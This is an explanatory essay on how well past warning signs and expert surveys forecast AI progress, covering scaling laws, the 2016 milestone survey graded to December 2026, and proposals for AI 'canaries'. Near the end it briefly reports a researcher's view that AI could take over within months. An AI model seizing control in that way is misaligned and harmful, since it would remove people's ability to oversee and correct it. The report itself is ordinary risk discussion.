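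The dates don't quite match, because Amodei also said that he wrote the document just after GPT-1 came out, which was in June 2018. He recalled that when he first saw the gains from scale in 2019, he thought there was only about a 50% chance they would lead where he hoped. So he may well have had the idea by 2017 or 2018, but he was not sure of it.

Two dated records partly support Amodei. Hestness and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by him and his co-authors with an early power law in speech recognition. He and one other researcher also produced OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, which argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth in compute would soon stop. Neither record contains a prediction that a program trained on text would become a general-purpose model.

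Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in an earlier interview that there was no satisfying explanation of why scaling works, and that it was "almost entirely an empirical fact". The early believers in scaling had therefore extrapolated a trend without a theory to explain it. Others must have been just as confident in 2017 about ideas that failed, but they are rarely interviewed about those ideas now.

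### Was scale enough?

Most researchers at the time saw no clear path to general AI, and leading ones told the National Science and Technology Council so. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that neural networks needed too much data and were bad at applying what they had learned to new situations. He thought they would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general AI.

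Plenty of published results supported Marcus. OpenAI's sentiment network stopped improving on Yelp reviews, Google's translation network did poorly on Spanish to Japanese, and the power law for word prediction was discouraging. His complaint about transfer fairly described 2017, but it looked much weaker after GPT and BERT, and weaker still in 2020, when GPT-3 did well on Winograd schemas without extra training.

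The complaint about data has lasted longer. Patel put a version of it to Amodei, as a possible reading of the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. On this view, developers are scaling the wrong thing, because a system that learned the way people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet.

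Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models need to train on trillions of words when no person sees anywhere near that many. He guessed that this probably doesn't matter, because a trained model can learn quickly from the text it is working on. By late 2026 he appears to be right for many practical purposes. Claude, which learned in this inefficient way, helped Levent Alpöge find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026. Jobs that depend on learning from a few experiences, without many examples to practice on, would be a harder test.

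Still, the sceptics were literally correct that scale alone would not be enough. Developers also needed the transformer and more varied text. Amodei recalls that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary writing and didn't generalize well, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and did. He remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, although nobody had trained it to do that.

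Developers later added a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as in DeepSeek-R1. Amodei said in 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains and that the newer stage had begun to scale in the same way. He said scores on mathematics contests rose steadily each time the amount of training was multiplied.

The Baidu formula helps explain why better methods matter so much. The error in word prediction falls slowly as data grows, so a new design that cuts the error by 10% helps about as much as using five times the data. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of text prediction roughly every eight months since 2012, though they thought the growth in computing had contributed even more. Their data end in 2023. Much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason, so the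 share due to better methods has probably risen.

The additions that worked were mostly ways to train large neural networks more efficiently, on better data or for longer. They differed less from existing methods than the sceptics expected, many of whom thought AI would need built-in rules or a new theory of common sense.

### How good a sign was it?

The council gave no dates for its list, so only the forecasts about parts of it can be graded on timing. Brundage's forecast was too early by less than a year. Sutskever was right about the growth in spending but wrong about the total. The power law did very well, because developers kept using similar formulas to plan models thousands of times larger than any Baidu tested.

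Research on transfer learning and scale contributed more to today's general-purpose models than any other warning sign from 2014 to 2017. Pretraining on text, the transformer and predictable gains from scale are all central to those models. Developers returned to AlphaGo's main contribution only after about eight years, but they never stopped using these methods.

No single result deserved much weight, but by December 2017 the results together suggested that one method could serve many tasks, that skills learned on one task could speed up learning another, and that more data would keep helping. That justified a likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises a 25% probability to 40%. Someone who had already raised their estimate because of pretraining in image recognition should have raised it less this time, since that pretraining was evidence for the same pattern.

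AlphaGo justified about that much at most, and it was front-page news. To notice the signs in this section, an observer had to pick out a handful of papers, most of them about translation or product reviews, from the thousands published in those years. The council's list could have made the search easier, because it had already named transfer learning and the merging of methods as things to look for. But it gave no test for whether either had happened, and when Brundage wrote one for transfer learning, the research of 2017 failed it.

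## Thirty-two milestones from a 2016 survey of researchers

A few months before the council published its undated list, several hundred machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 much more specific tasks. Because the task list dates from 2016, their answers are a useful check on famous cases like Go and driverless cars, which are easy to pick with hindsight. The list includes tasks that AI has since mastered, tasks that it hasn't, and some that few people have thought about since, such as playing Angry Birds.

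### How the survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them responded. Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, picked at random, so each task got only a small number of answers, from 24 for StarCraft to 52 for working out the physical laws of a virtual world.

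AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the tasks. Many were demanding. One required a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and another required a program to transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person. The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", which, as with Atari, meant that a leading lab could do it with a year's work. A task can therefore be feasible even if nobody has done it, so it is easier to show that a forecast came true than that it failed.

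### Two wordings, two sets of dates

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the others how likely each task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions are about the same beliefs, so the answers should match, but often they didn't.

| Task | Years until a 50% chance (median) | Chance within 10 years (median) |
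|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 25% |
| Compose a top-40 pop song | 10 | 27.5% |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 10 | 30% |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 50% |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 10 | 65% |

The essay task shows the problem best. People asked for a year gave it a 50% chance by 2023, while people asked for a probability gave it the same chance only by 2036. The median answers gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance by 2026 when the question asked for a year, but only 16 when it asked for a probability. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers and got 20.

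AI Impacts concluded that people consistently forecast later dates when asked for a probability. Levermore checked ten tasks and thought "consistently" was too strong, which seems right. Fifteen tasks had a median of exactly 10 years, so their 10-year probabilities should all have been 50%. Seven were below 50%, five were exactly 50% and three were above it.

Wording made an even bigger difference to the forecasts about AI as a whole. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but others who were asked about automating every occupation gave a figure of 122 years. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Any claim that "experts expected" something in a particular year therefore depends on the wording of the question. The forecasts below are the number of years until respondents saw a 50%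 chance of the milestone, except where the text gives a probability.

### The score in February 2023

Levermore graded all 32 tasks six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, he compared the results with what the researchers had expected after five and a half years. He judged that 10 tasks had been met, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. To estimate how many the researchers had expected, he sorted the tasks by rough probability and added up:

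(4 × 5%) + (14 × 15%) + (6 × 30%) + (5 × 55%) + (2 × 80%) + (1 × 90%) ≈ 9.4

The researchers were therefore very close on the total, but many of their individual forecasts could still be wrong if errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

Levermore's Brier score for the individual forecasts was 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. (A second copy of his post, Levermore (2023), *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19 and doesn't explain the difference.) He used only the three probabilities that respondents had attached to years and rounded down between them, which made the respondents look more cautious than they were. For example, researchers gave the Python code milestone a 10% chance after 3 years and a 50% chance after 10, so he counted their forecast for 2022 as 10%.

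A score of 0.21 is not very impressive, because a person who gave every task the same 30% chance, without knowing which tasks would come first, would have scored 0.215.

To test whether the researchers could tell which areas would progress fastest, Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, so the dates for folding laundry might end up attached to a mathematics contest. Shuffling preserves the researchers' overall optimism but removes whatever they knew about particular tasks. If they had known nothing about which tasks were easier, it would have made no difference to the score on average. The score got worse, rising to 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that they could tell.

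But he tried only one shuffle, and its score of 0.31 was worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles of his table. Roughly one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts. The researchers probably knew something about the order, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 suggests.

Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The researchers had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being met by Levermore's cutoff, and four of them were. The other four were three game tasks (StarCraft, Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes) and one robotics task, folding laundry. Six more tasks were met before their 50% date. Five of those involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that have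 no settled answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game.

Some of his verdicts are debatable. A looser reading of "feasible" would reverse his verdict on Atari, for example. That would weaken the finding about games but have little effect on the finding about robots.

### Mathematics arrived decades early

The biggest errors came later, in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to take 35 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a six-hour mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, and 50 years to prove publishable theorems routinely. Respondents who were asked for probabilities gave each milestone a 5% chance within ten years. If both came true, each forecast has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, where the worst possible score is 1.

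The Putnam forecast came true in December 2025. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, 4,329 students took the exam. The best score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2. A proctor gave the problems to a start-up called Axiom as each half of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's program solved all 12 with computer-checked proofs in Lean. *LEAP* (2026) lists two more systems that later solved all 12.

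Axiom's program finished only eight of its proofs before the exam ended. Each problem is worth 10 points, so under the students' time limit it would have earned about 80 points, well below the top student. However, the survey didn't mention a time limit, and this objection soon mattered much less, because by the following spring models were solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians.

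*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes three AI results in mathematics from 2026. In January, models solved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that experts generally regarded as relatively easy. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten small results from their current research as a test, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proved about half. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians consider the disproof worthy of a top journal.

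The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a 15-year gap between AI succeeding at the Putnam exam and at research mathematics. The actual gap was about five months, at least for a single research-quality result.

The survey's milestone required AI to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", including "generating the theorems to prove", and the theorems had to be good enough for top journals. The best test is OpenAI's release of October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems. About 156 of the results (42%) came with a complete computer-checked proof.

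The milestone requires the AI to work "autonomously". Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this condition less well because Alpöge guided Claude towards it.

"Routinely" depends on what one counts. The model succeeded on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had attempted. No mathematician could solve 9% of a list of major open problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result takes, on average, about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) goes further, saying that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

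Liu thinks many of the October results are good enough to publish in top journals. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that, according to Axiom, five leading journals had accepted its program's proofs by May, although people wrote the accompanying articles.

The condition about generating theorems is the doubtful one. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already posed. In 27% of the 372 cases, OpenAI claims a result for only a special case of the original problem, so the model presumably helped choose a statement it could prove. But choosing a weaker version of someone else's problem is very different from thinking of a good one. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) describes programs that can generate conjectures in bulk and screen out the trivial ones, and notes that earlier work did not aim to choose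 important problems.

A strict grader could therefore mark the theorem task as unmet, but the forecast was still badly wrong. It implied that in 2026 AI would still be 25 years from matching a good undergraduate. The one missing condition is also unlikely to take another 40 years.

### The list in December 2026

The ten-year period in the survey's questions ended in the summer of 2026. The table covers 11 of the 32 tasks, in the order the researchers expected AI to achieve them.

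| Task | 2016 forecast (50% chance) | What has happened | Source | Doubt over the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | Met by February 2023 | Levermore | AI beat professionals in other matches, not in the tournament itself |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 4 years | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore | A leading lab could perhaps have done it if it had tried |
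| Fold laundry like a store employee | 5.5 years | Robots can fold clothes, but were still slow in late 2025 | Robot makers' demonstrations | Must match people on speed as well as quality |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 years | Met in 2023 | GPT-4's exam results | Must also pass plagiarism detectors |
| Write simple Python code | 10 years | Met by February 2023 | Levermore | Little |
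| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 10 years | Met by February 2023 | Levermore | The comparison is with a typical person, not a professional |
| Build any LEGO set | 10 years | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore | "Any" set is a very high bar |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 10 years | Probably met in April 2026 | Beijing half-marathon result | Different distance |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 years | Unmet in February 2023 | Levermore | The list measures sales |
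| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | Met in December 2025 | Axiom | Four of the 12 proofs came after the exam ended |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 years | Mostly met in 2026 | Liu, OpenAI | People still chose most of the problems |

One milestone was a program that could write Python code for an algorithm like quicksort, a standard sorting method that computer science students learn early. General-purpose models reached this milestone well before 2026, somewhat earlier than the researchers had forecast. By 2026, they were carrying out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The survey included no harder programming task, so its forecasts gave no indication of how far AI coding would advance over the ten years.

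Progress in writing is harder to grade. Levermore marked the history essay as unmet in February 2023. The following month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in Advanced Placement US History, an exam that includes essays and that American high-school students take for college credit. That timing matches the seven-year forecast almost exactly, and the people who gave a 25% chance by 2026 were too pessimistic.

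The bestseller forecast is not due until 2046, and respondents who gave probabilities gave it a 1% chance of happening within ten years. It is also a poor measure of writing ability. A famous name and a large advertising budget help a book reach the list, so a model might write well enough and still miss it. A model's novel might also reach the list without anyone finding out that a model wrote it, because a person who publishes it under their own name has good reason to keep quiet.

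### Easy for people, hard for machines

The researchers expected AI to fold laundry more than 44 years before it could do research mathematics, but the mathematics came first. They put Angry Birds near the start of the list and the Putnam math competition near the end, and AI may well have reached those two in reverse order too. The tasks that arrived in roughly the expected order, such as writing an essay and writing Python code, were mostly in the middle of the list.

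The respondents seem to have judged many tasks by how hard they are for people. Almost anyone can fold a shirt, but very few people can win the Putnam. This was a known mistake by the 1980s, when the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that adult reasoning is comparatively easy for computers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old are very hard. Perhaps the respondents knew this and still couldn't imagine a machine doing original mathematics.

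Axiom's account of the Putnam gives a smaller example of this. Nearly all of the company's mathematicians failed to solve one problem that the program solved in five hours. On another, the mathematicians and the program found the same natural argument. A person can sketch it in a couple of paragraphs, but the program needed 2,054 lines and more than eight hours to write it out in Lean. Axiom says it has no good theory of what makes a problem hard for a machine.

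Computers can check proofs, and models had plenty of mathematical writing to learn from first. Developments after AlphaGo suggest that these two advantages are part of the answer. A robot that folds laundry has neither. There is no written record of how hard fingers should press on a sleeve, and a failed attempt takes as long in the real world as a successful one. The survey's respondents could have noticed that proofs are easier to check than folded laundry without foreseeing language models, although the difference is much easier to notice now.

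### Laundry, LEGO and the dishwasher

Physical tasks were popular as signs of advanced AI. The survey's milestones included folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running a race. Other proposed signs were the council's housecleaning robot and the dishwasher robot that one of Yudkowsky's panellists correctly ruled out for the next two years.

Robots have improved a great deal since then. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often made mistakes. That November it reported that a newer system had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Both systems were built on general-purpose models that had learned from images and text, so robots, like driverless cars, were benefiting from progress in other areas of AI.

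The robots that people could order for their homes were less impressive. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot, for delivery from 2026. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a person wearing a headset controlled it from another room, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The company planned to offer remote operators for chores that the robot couldn't yet do alone. NEO was still far from doing a full round of housecleaning by itself.

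Some experts think the remaining problem is fundamental. Rodney Brooks, whose predictions of slow progress on driverless cars mostly held up, argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, because so much human dexterity depends on touch. His record on deep learning is a reason for some caution, but his argument is at least consistent with the tasks that proved hard for robots.

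The survey's ten-year forecast for the 5 km race was almost exactly right, if a result from a longer race counts as evidence. In April 2025 the winning robot in a Beijing half marathon took about 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor won in about 50 minutes, well under the human record of about 57. At that average speed it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run the distance.

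Running and folding are both physical tasks, but running is much easier for a computer to learn. A simulator can model legs on a road quite accurately, so a program can get years of practice in a few days, and a stopwatch gives a clear result. Cloth bends in far too many ways to simulate well. Karpathy's list of what made Go convenient, including a perfect simulator and an indisputable score, would have been a better guide to which robot would succeed first than the fact that both tasks need a body.

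Anyone who waited for a household robot before taking AI seriously would have missed ChatGPT and most of what followed. Robots still folded laundry slowly when a program solved the whole Putnam exam in December 2025, and the first research result from an AI worthy of a top journal followed in May 2026. Household robots were a reasonable sign of when machines would take over housework or warehouse jobs, but a bad sign of progress in reasoning, which didn't depend on physical dexterity.

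The absence of such a robot was still weak evidence that advanced AI was far off. Suppose the robot had a 50% chance of arriving by 2022 if advanced AI was fairly near, as the researchers thought likely anyway, and a 40% chance if advanced AI was far off. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which lowers a 25% probability to 22%. This effect is close to that of the delay to driverless cars, and is also in the wrong direction. The two delays had much the same cause, so someone who had already lowered their estimate because of the cars should have lowered it very little more because of the robot.

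### What the fixed list confirms and corrects

The survey confirms that language and code moved ahead while work in the physical world fell behind. Nobody chose its milestones to show this split, whereas driverless cars and the Winograd schemas alone could have been a misleading pair, picked for their contrast.

The survey corrects the impression that people in this period were usually too optimistic. The car companies, Hinton and Brundage all expected too much too soon, and their mistakes are memorable. But the surveyed researchers were about right on how many milestones would be met by 2023. Their ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 tasks by the summer of 2026. Levermore counted 10 as met, and the essay, the Putnam and the race bring the total to 13, or 14 with the theorems. Others that he marked as unmet, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, have very probably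 been met since, so if anything the researchers expected slightly too little.

The forecasts about games need more careful interpretation. The survey began seven weeks after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, and the researchers gave poker, Angry Birds and StarCraft some of the earliest dates on the list. The match may have made them too confident about other games. Labs also lost interest in some of these games once they had shown what they wanted to show, so a few of the misses may reflect what researchers wanted to work on more than what they could do.

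The survey can only test predictions about when AI would manage each task. Those dates don't show whether the methods used for one task would carry over to others, and the most informative development of the period, one pretrained model that could take on many kinds of work, was not among the 32 milestones. Grace and colleagues asked separately about writing an essay, writing code and answering a factual question, as most people would have in 2016, and no respondent gave a date for a single system that could do all three.

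AI Impacts reports that another part of the survey asked respondents to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold over the previous decade instead of 20-fold. The median answer was that AI would have made 50% less progress, the same loss they expected if algorithms had improved half as much. So the typical researcher in 2016 already thought that cheaper computing had mattered about as much as better algorithms, which was close to right. The same group gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years.

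## What separated the informative signs from the misleading ones

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were nearly right about how many milestones AI would reach, but hardly anyone in those years knew which achievements to watch. The table ranks the main signs by how much each should have changed an observer's belief that advanced AI was near. A likelihood ratio of 1 means no change.

| Sign | Timetable | Carry-over | Likelihood ratio |
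|---|---|---|---|
| Success on language tests in 2019 | Mixed | Nearly all of the method | 2.5 |
| Transfer learning and gains from scale, by the end of 2017 | Less than a year late | The most of any sign | About 2 |
| Reuse of pretrained image networks | No dated forecast | High | About 2 |
| AlphaGo's wins | Years early | Substantial, after about eight years | 1.5 to 2 |
| Rising Atari scores | Good one year ahead | Some training methods | About 1.2 |
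| A lower error rate than a person on ImageNet | On time | High, through the networks behind it | 1.1 |
| Self-driving demonstrations | Years late | Little | Barely above 1 |

Things that failed to happen also influenced people. Low scores on language tests in 2016 (a ratio of about 0.9), the lack of a household robot by 2022 (about 0.83), and the scarcity of driverless cars in 2020 (about 0.8) were each a reason to think advanced AI was slightly less likely to be near, but general-purpose models arrived anyway.

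### Six possible explanations

The signs near the top of the table mostly came from general methods. Pretraining on text helped with working out what pronouns refer to, school science and English exams, while Deep Blue's rules were useless outside chess. The Atari program fits this pattern less well, because DeepMind used one design and the same settings for 49 games, yet the rising scores justified a ratio of only 1.2. AlphaZero was more general than the first AlphaGo partly because it learned from scratch, but that approach has mostly not carried over. The Atari program and AlphaZero were general only across games, which all have clear results and allow endless practice. Signs were more informative when the method behind them worked on tasks that people had thought needed different skills.

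The variety of the tasks behind a sign again mattered more than their number, because many similar tasks add little. The three language results of 2019 were better evidence together than any one of them, and Baidu's power law covered four fields. The Atari median covered dozens of games, but it was weaker evidence than AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Trends could also fail, as Bostrom's trend of one dan a year did as soon as the methods changed.

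A third possibility is that the misleading signs were tests a program could pass with skills specific to that test. Chess fits, and so does ImageNet, where telling apart 120 breeds of dog raised a program's score. The Winograd schemas don't fit, because the programs that did well on them had learned from text in general. Tests that can't be passed with such specific skills also tend to be passed too late to serve as warnings. General-purpose models passed the University of Tokyo's exam in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, so that result could not have helped anyone predict ChatGPT.

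Low tolerance for error explains much of the wait for driverless cars, but differences in tolerance don't explain the order of the table. Atari, ImageNet and the language tests all allowed mistakes, yet their ratios range from 1.1 to 2.5. Error tolerance is more useful for interpreting delays, because slow progress on a task that allows almost no errors shows little about AI in general.

Cars also have to deal with the physical world, so we can't tell from them which of the two obstacles mattered more. Laundry helps separate the two, because a robot that drops a shirt does no harm. Robots were still folding slowly in late 2025, so physical work seems to be hard even where mistakes do little harm. There are exceptions, though. A robot ran a half marathon faster than any person roughly when the 2016 survey would have suggested, and the low language scores of 2016 were misleading even though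 they involved no physical task.

Finally, the signs measured different things. Signs of adoption did badly because the number of radiologists or robotaxi rides depends on law, prices and demand as well as on software. Signs of resources were more useful than they looked at the time. The extra computing behind the best Atari scores and OpenAI's chart of training compute both reflected a growth in spending that later mattered a great deal, though the chart did not help anyone spot the transformer. Measures of ability appear at both ends of the table, so a sign that measured ability was not necessarily informative.

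The best of these explanations is that one method succeeded on very different tasks. If every ability needed its own method, advanced AI would probably be far off, and one method would be unlikely to succeed on three unrelated tests within three months. That success therefore has a high likelihood ratio. The serious consequences of errors and the need for physical work explain two of the three misleading absences. The third, the low language scores of 2016, was misleading because the right method was about to arrive.

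### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

Even a good sign is little use if people don't act on it. In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that nobody should wait for a convincing sign of AGI, because there would be no "fire alarm". He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%.

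Yudkowsky's explanation was that people are afraid of looking foolish. Most fire alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. But an alarm creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky concluded that any evidence short of AGI itself would be open to dispute. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky also thought AI's first impressive achievements would tend to be on tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

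Grace (2021), who led the 2016 survey, doubts that fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, the person alone jumped up to investigate, but the people sitting with actors stayed in the room. Grace thinks groups usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence builds, discussion spreads and a few brave people speak out early.

Events since then look more like Grace's account. ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Worrying about AGI became respectable before most experts thought it had arrived. But people still disagree about how urgent the danger is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could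 take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, but the article also has a section on the many sceptics.

Yudkowsky's claim that the evidence would stay open to dispute has held up better. He compares the Riemann proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb but comes from a process that might go further. The proof was a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that forecasts on Metaculus had put it at about 2035, and according to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that it was a huge surprise even after the year's earlier results, and not only to sceptics. Yet people still disagree about whether it means that dangerous AI is near. Yudkowsky may have been too optimistic, because he expected a working AGI to settle the matter, and people now dispute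 whether one exists.

However, evidence can be open to dispute and still be strong. Yudkowsky also expected people to remain about equally uncertain until very near the end. That would be right if progress depended on insights that arrive at random. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, however many have already failed. This is true even just before the final roll, so past rolls can't serve as a leading indicator.

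AI progress has been less random than that. Error in predicting text fell smoothly and measurably as data and computing power grew. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for AlphaGo (1.5), transfer and scale (2) and the 2019 language tests (2.5) gives 7.5, which would have raised a 25% probability to 71%. That is too high, because the language tests were partly evidence of the same thing as transfer and scale. A combined ratio of about 4 is more reasonable and gives 57%, which is still a large increase three years before ChatGPT.

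Yudkowsky's remaining point is that when a machine solves a problem early, people may have overrated that problem's difficulty. Suppose people rate each of ten problems 8 out of 10 for difficulty, but the problems' real difficulty for a machine ranges from 4 to 10. A machine will probably solve the 4 first. Its success mainly shows that people overrated that problem, not that machines can solve an 8.

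Any list of warning signs includes some tasks that are easier for machines than people think. Chess was a clear example. Many of the results OpenAI released in October may be examples too, because its model failed on most of the problems it attempted and presumably solved the ones that suited it best. Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because so many people had named it in advance. That makes it better evidence, but people had also named household robots and bestselling novels, and the proof came before either. One remedy is to choose a list of tasks beforehand and count both failures and successes, which the 2016 survey makes possible.

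### Etzioni's four canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was more hopeful about warnings. In February 2020 he published a list of warning signs he called "canaries", after the birds that coal miners used to carry to detect bad air. He left out games because he thought the people who designed the winning programs deserved the credit. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, because he thought a machine that passed it would already have reached human level.

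| Canary | Etzioni's standard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framing learning problems | A machine decides what it needs to learn and how | Partly met. Models work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games, but people still pose most research problems |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Partly met. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than people on city streets, but California has barred its driverless cars from freeways |
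| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting colleagues | Partly met. Models do well on medical questions, but none does a doctor's whole job |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met by 2023 at the latest |

Of the four warning signs, the first to appear was the one that involves only text and where mistakes do little harm. It had appeared by 2023, but anyone waiting for all four before acting would still be waiting.

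Etzioni could have noticed that AI was already making progress toward the conversation canary. He told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." But RoBERTa had scored 90% on sentences of this kind three months earlier, and two months before that, Etzioni's own institute had announced that Aristo could pass a school science exam. Alexa was a product people could buy in 2020, and it was well behind what researchers could do.

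A blog post, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence…”*, objects that Etzioni's "canaries", his warning signs for AI, may come too late. Etzioni wrote that after one collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on limits for AI. But he had chosen the canaries to show that human-level AI was close, and preparing for it might take many years. The post compares waiting for a canary's collapse with refusing to fund disease control until an epidemic has begun.

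This objection is hard to answer. Less than four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the Riemann proof. That might be enough time to prepare or far too little, and Etzioni didn't estimate how long preparation would take. The *Response* was itself too cautious about one canary. It agreed that machines probably wouldn't frame their own learning problems in an impressive way within ten years, but less than seven years later, the puzzle games have already made that doubtful.

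### Mapping which abilities come first

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge liked the idea and tried to make it systematic. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, proposed three steps:

1. Ask experts for milestones on the way to some important event, such as human-level AI.
2. Draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely.
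3. Watch the milestones with the most arrows leading out of them, because progress there should make many other advances possible.

To identify milestones, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts, 9 of them in machine learning and the rest in fields that included psychology, neuroscience and philosophy. They asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do, reasoning that researchers know the limits of their own methods better than the route to human-level AI. They then restated each limitation as an ability that AI still had to gain, which produced 34 milestones.

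One of these was *flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. Five arrows lead out of it.

| Arrow from flexible memory to | Reason |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old information | A system has to retrieve a memory before it can revise it |
| Learning continually | It has to keep and update earlier knowledge as it learns more |
| Learning from changing data | It has to adjust what it has stored when new data arrive |
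| Acting where rewards come late | It has to remember which actions led to the reward |
| Reasoning by analogy | It has to compare a new case with earlier ones |

One arrow leads into flexible memory, from the ability to form compact representations, since storing every detail would take too much space. Five arrows lead out, which made flexible memory a candidate canary. The other candidate in 2020 was the ability to form symbol-like representations, which can stand for different things as needed, as x does in algebra. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone 2024, a reprint of a 2021 article) adds the ability to reason about things that aren't visible, such as a person's intentions.

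These results only partly test the method, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves. They had wanted a varied group of experts to debate the map and vote on disagreements, and they describe their own version as far from definitive.

The candidate warning signs have a mixed record so far. In the map, symbol-like representations support grammar and mathematical reasoning, but models became very good at both without engineers building in such representations. The networks may have formed them during training. If so, the map could be right about the dependency, but an observer would have had trouble noticing that the warning sign had appeared. Flexible memory looks more promising. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra did much better when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves. Better memory helped it in unfamiliar situations, although other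 features of that software may explain part of the improvement.

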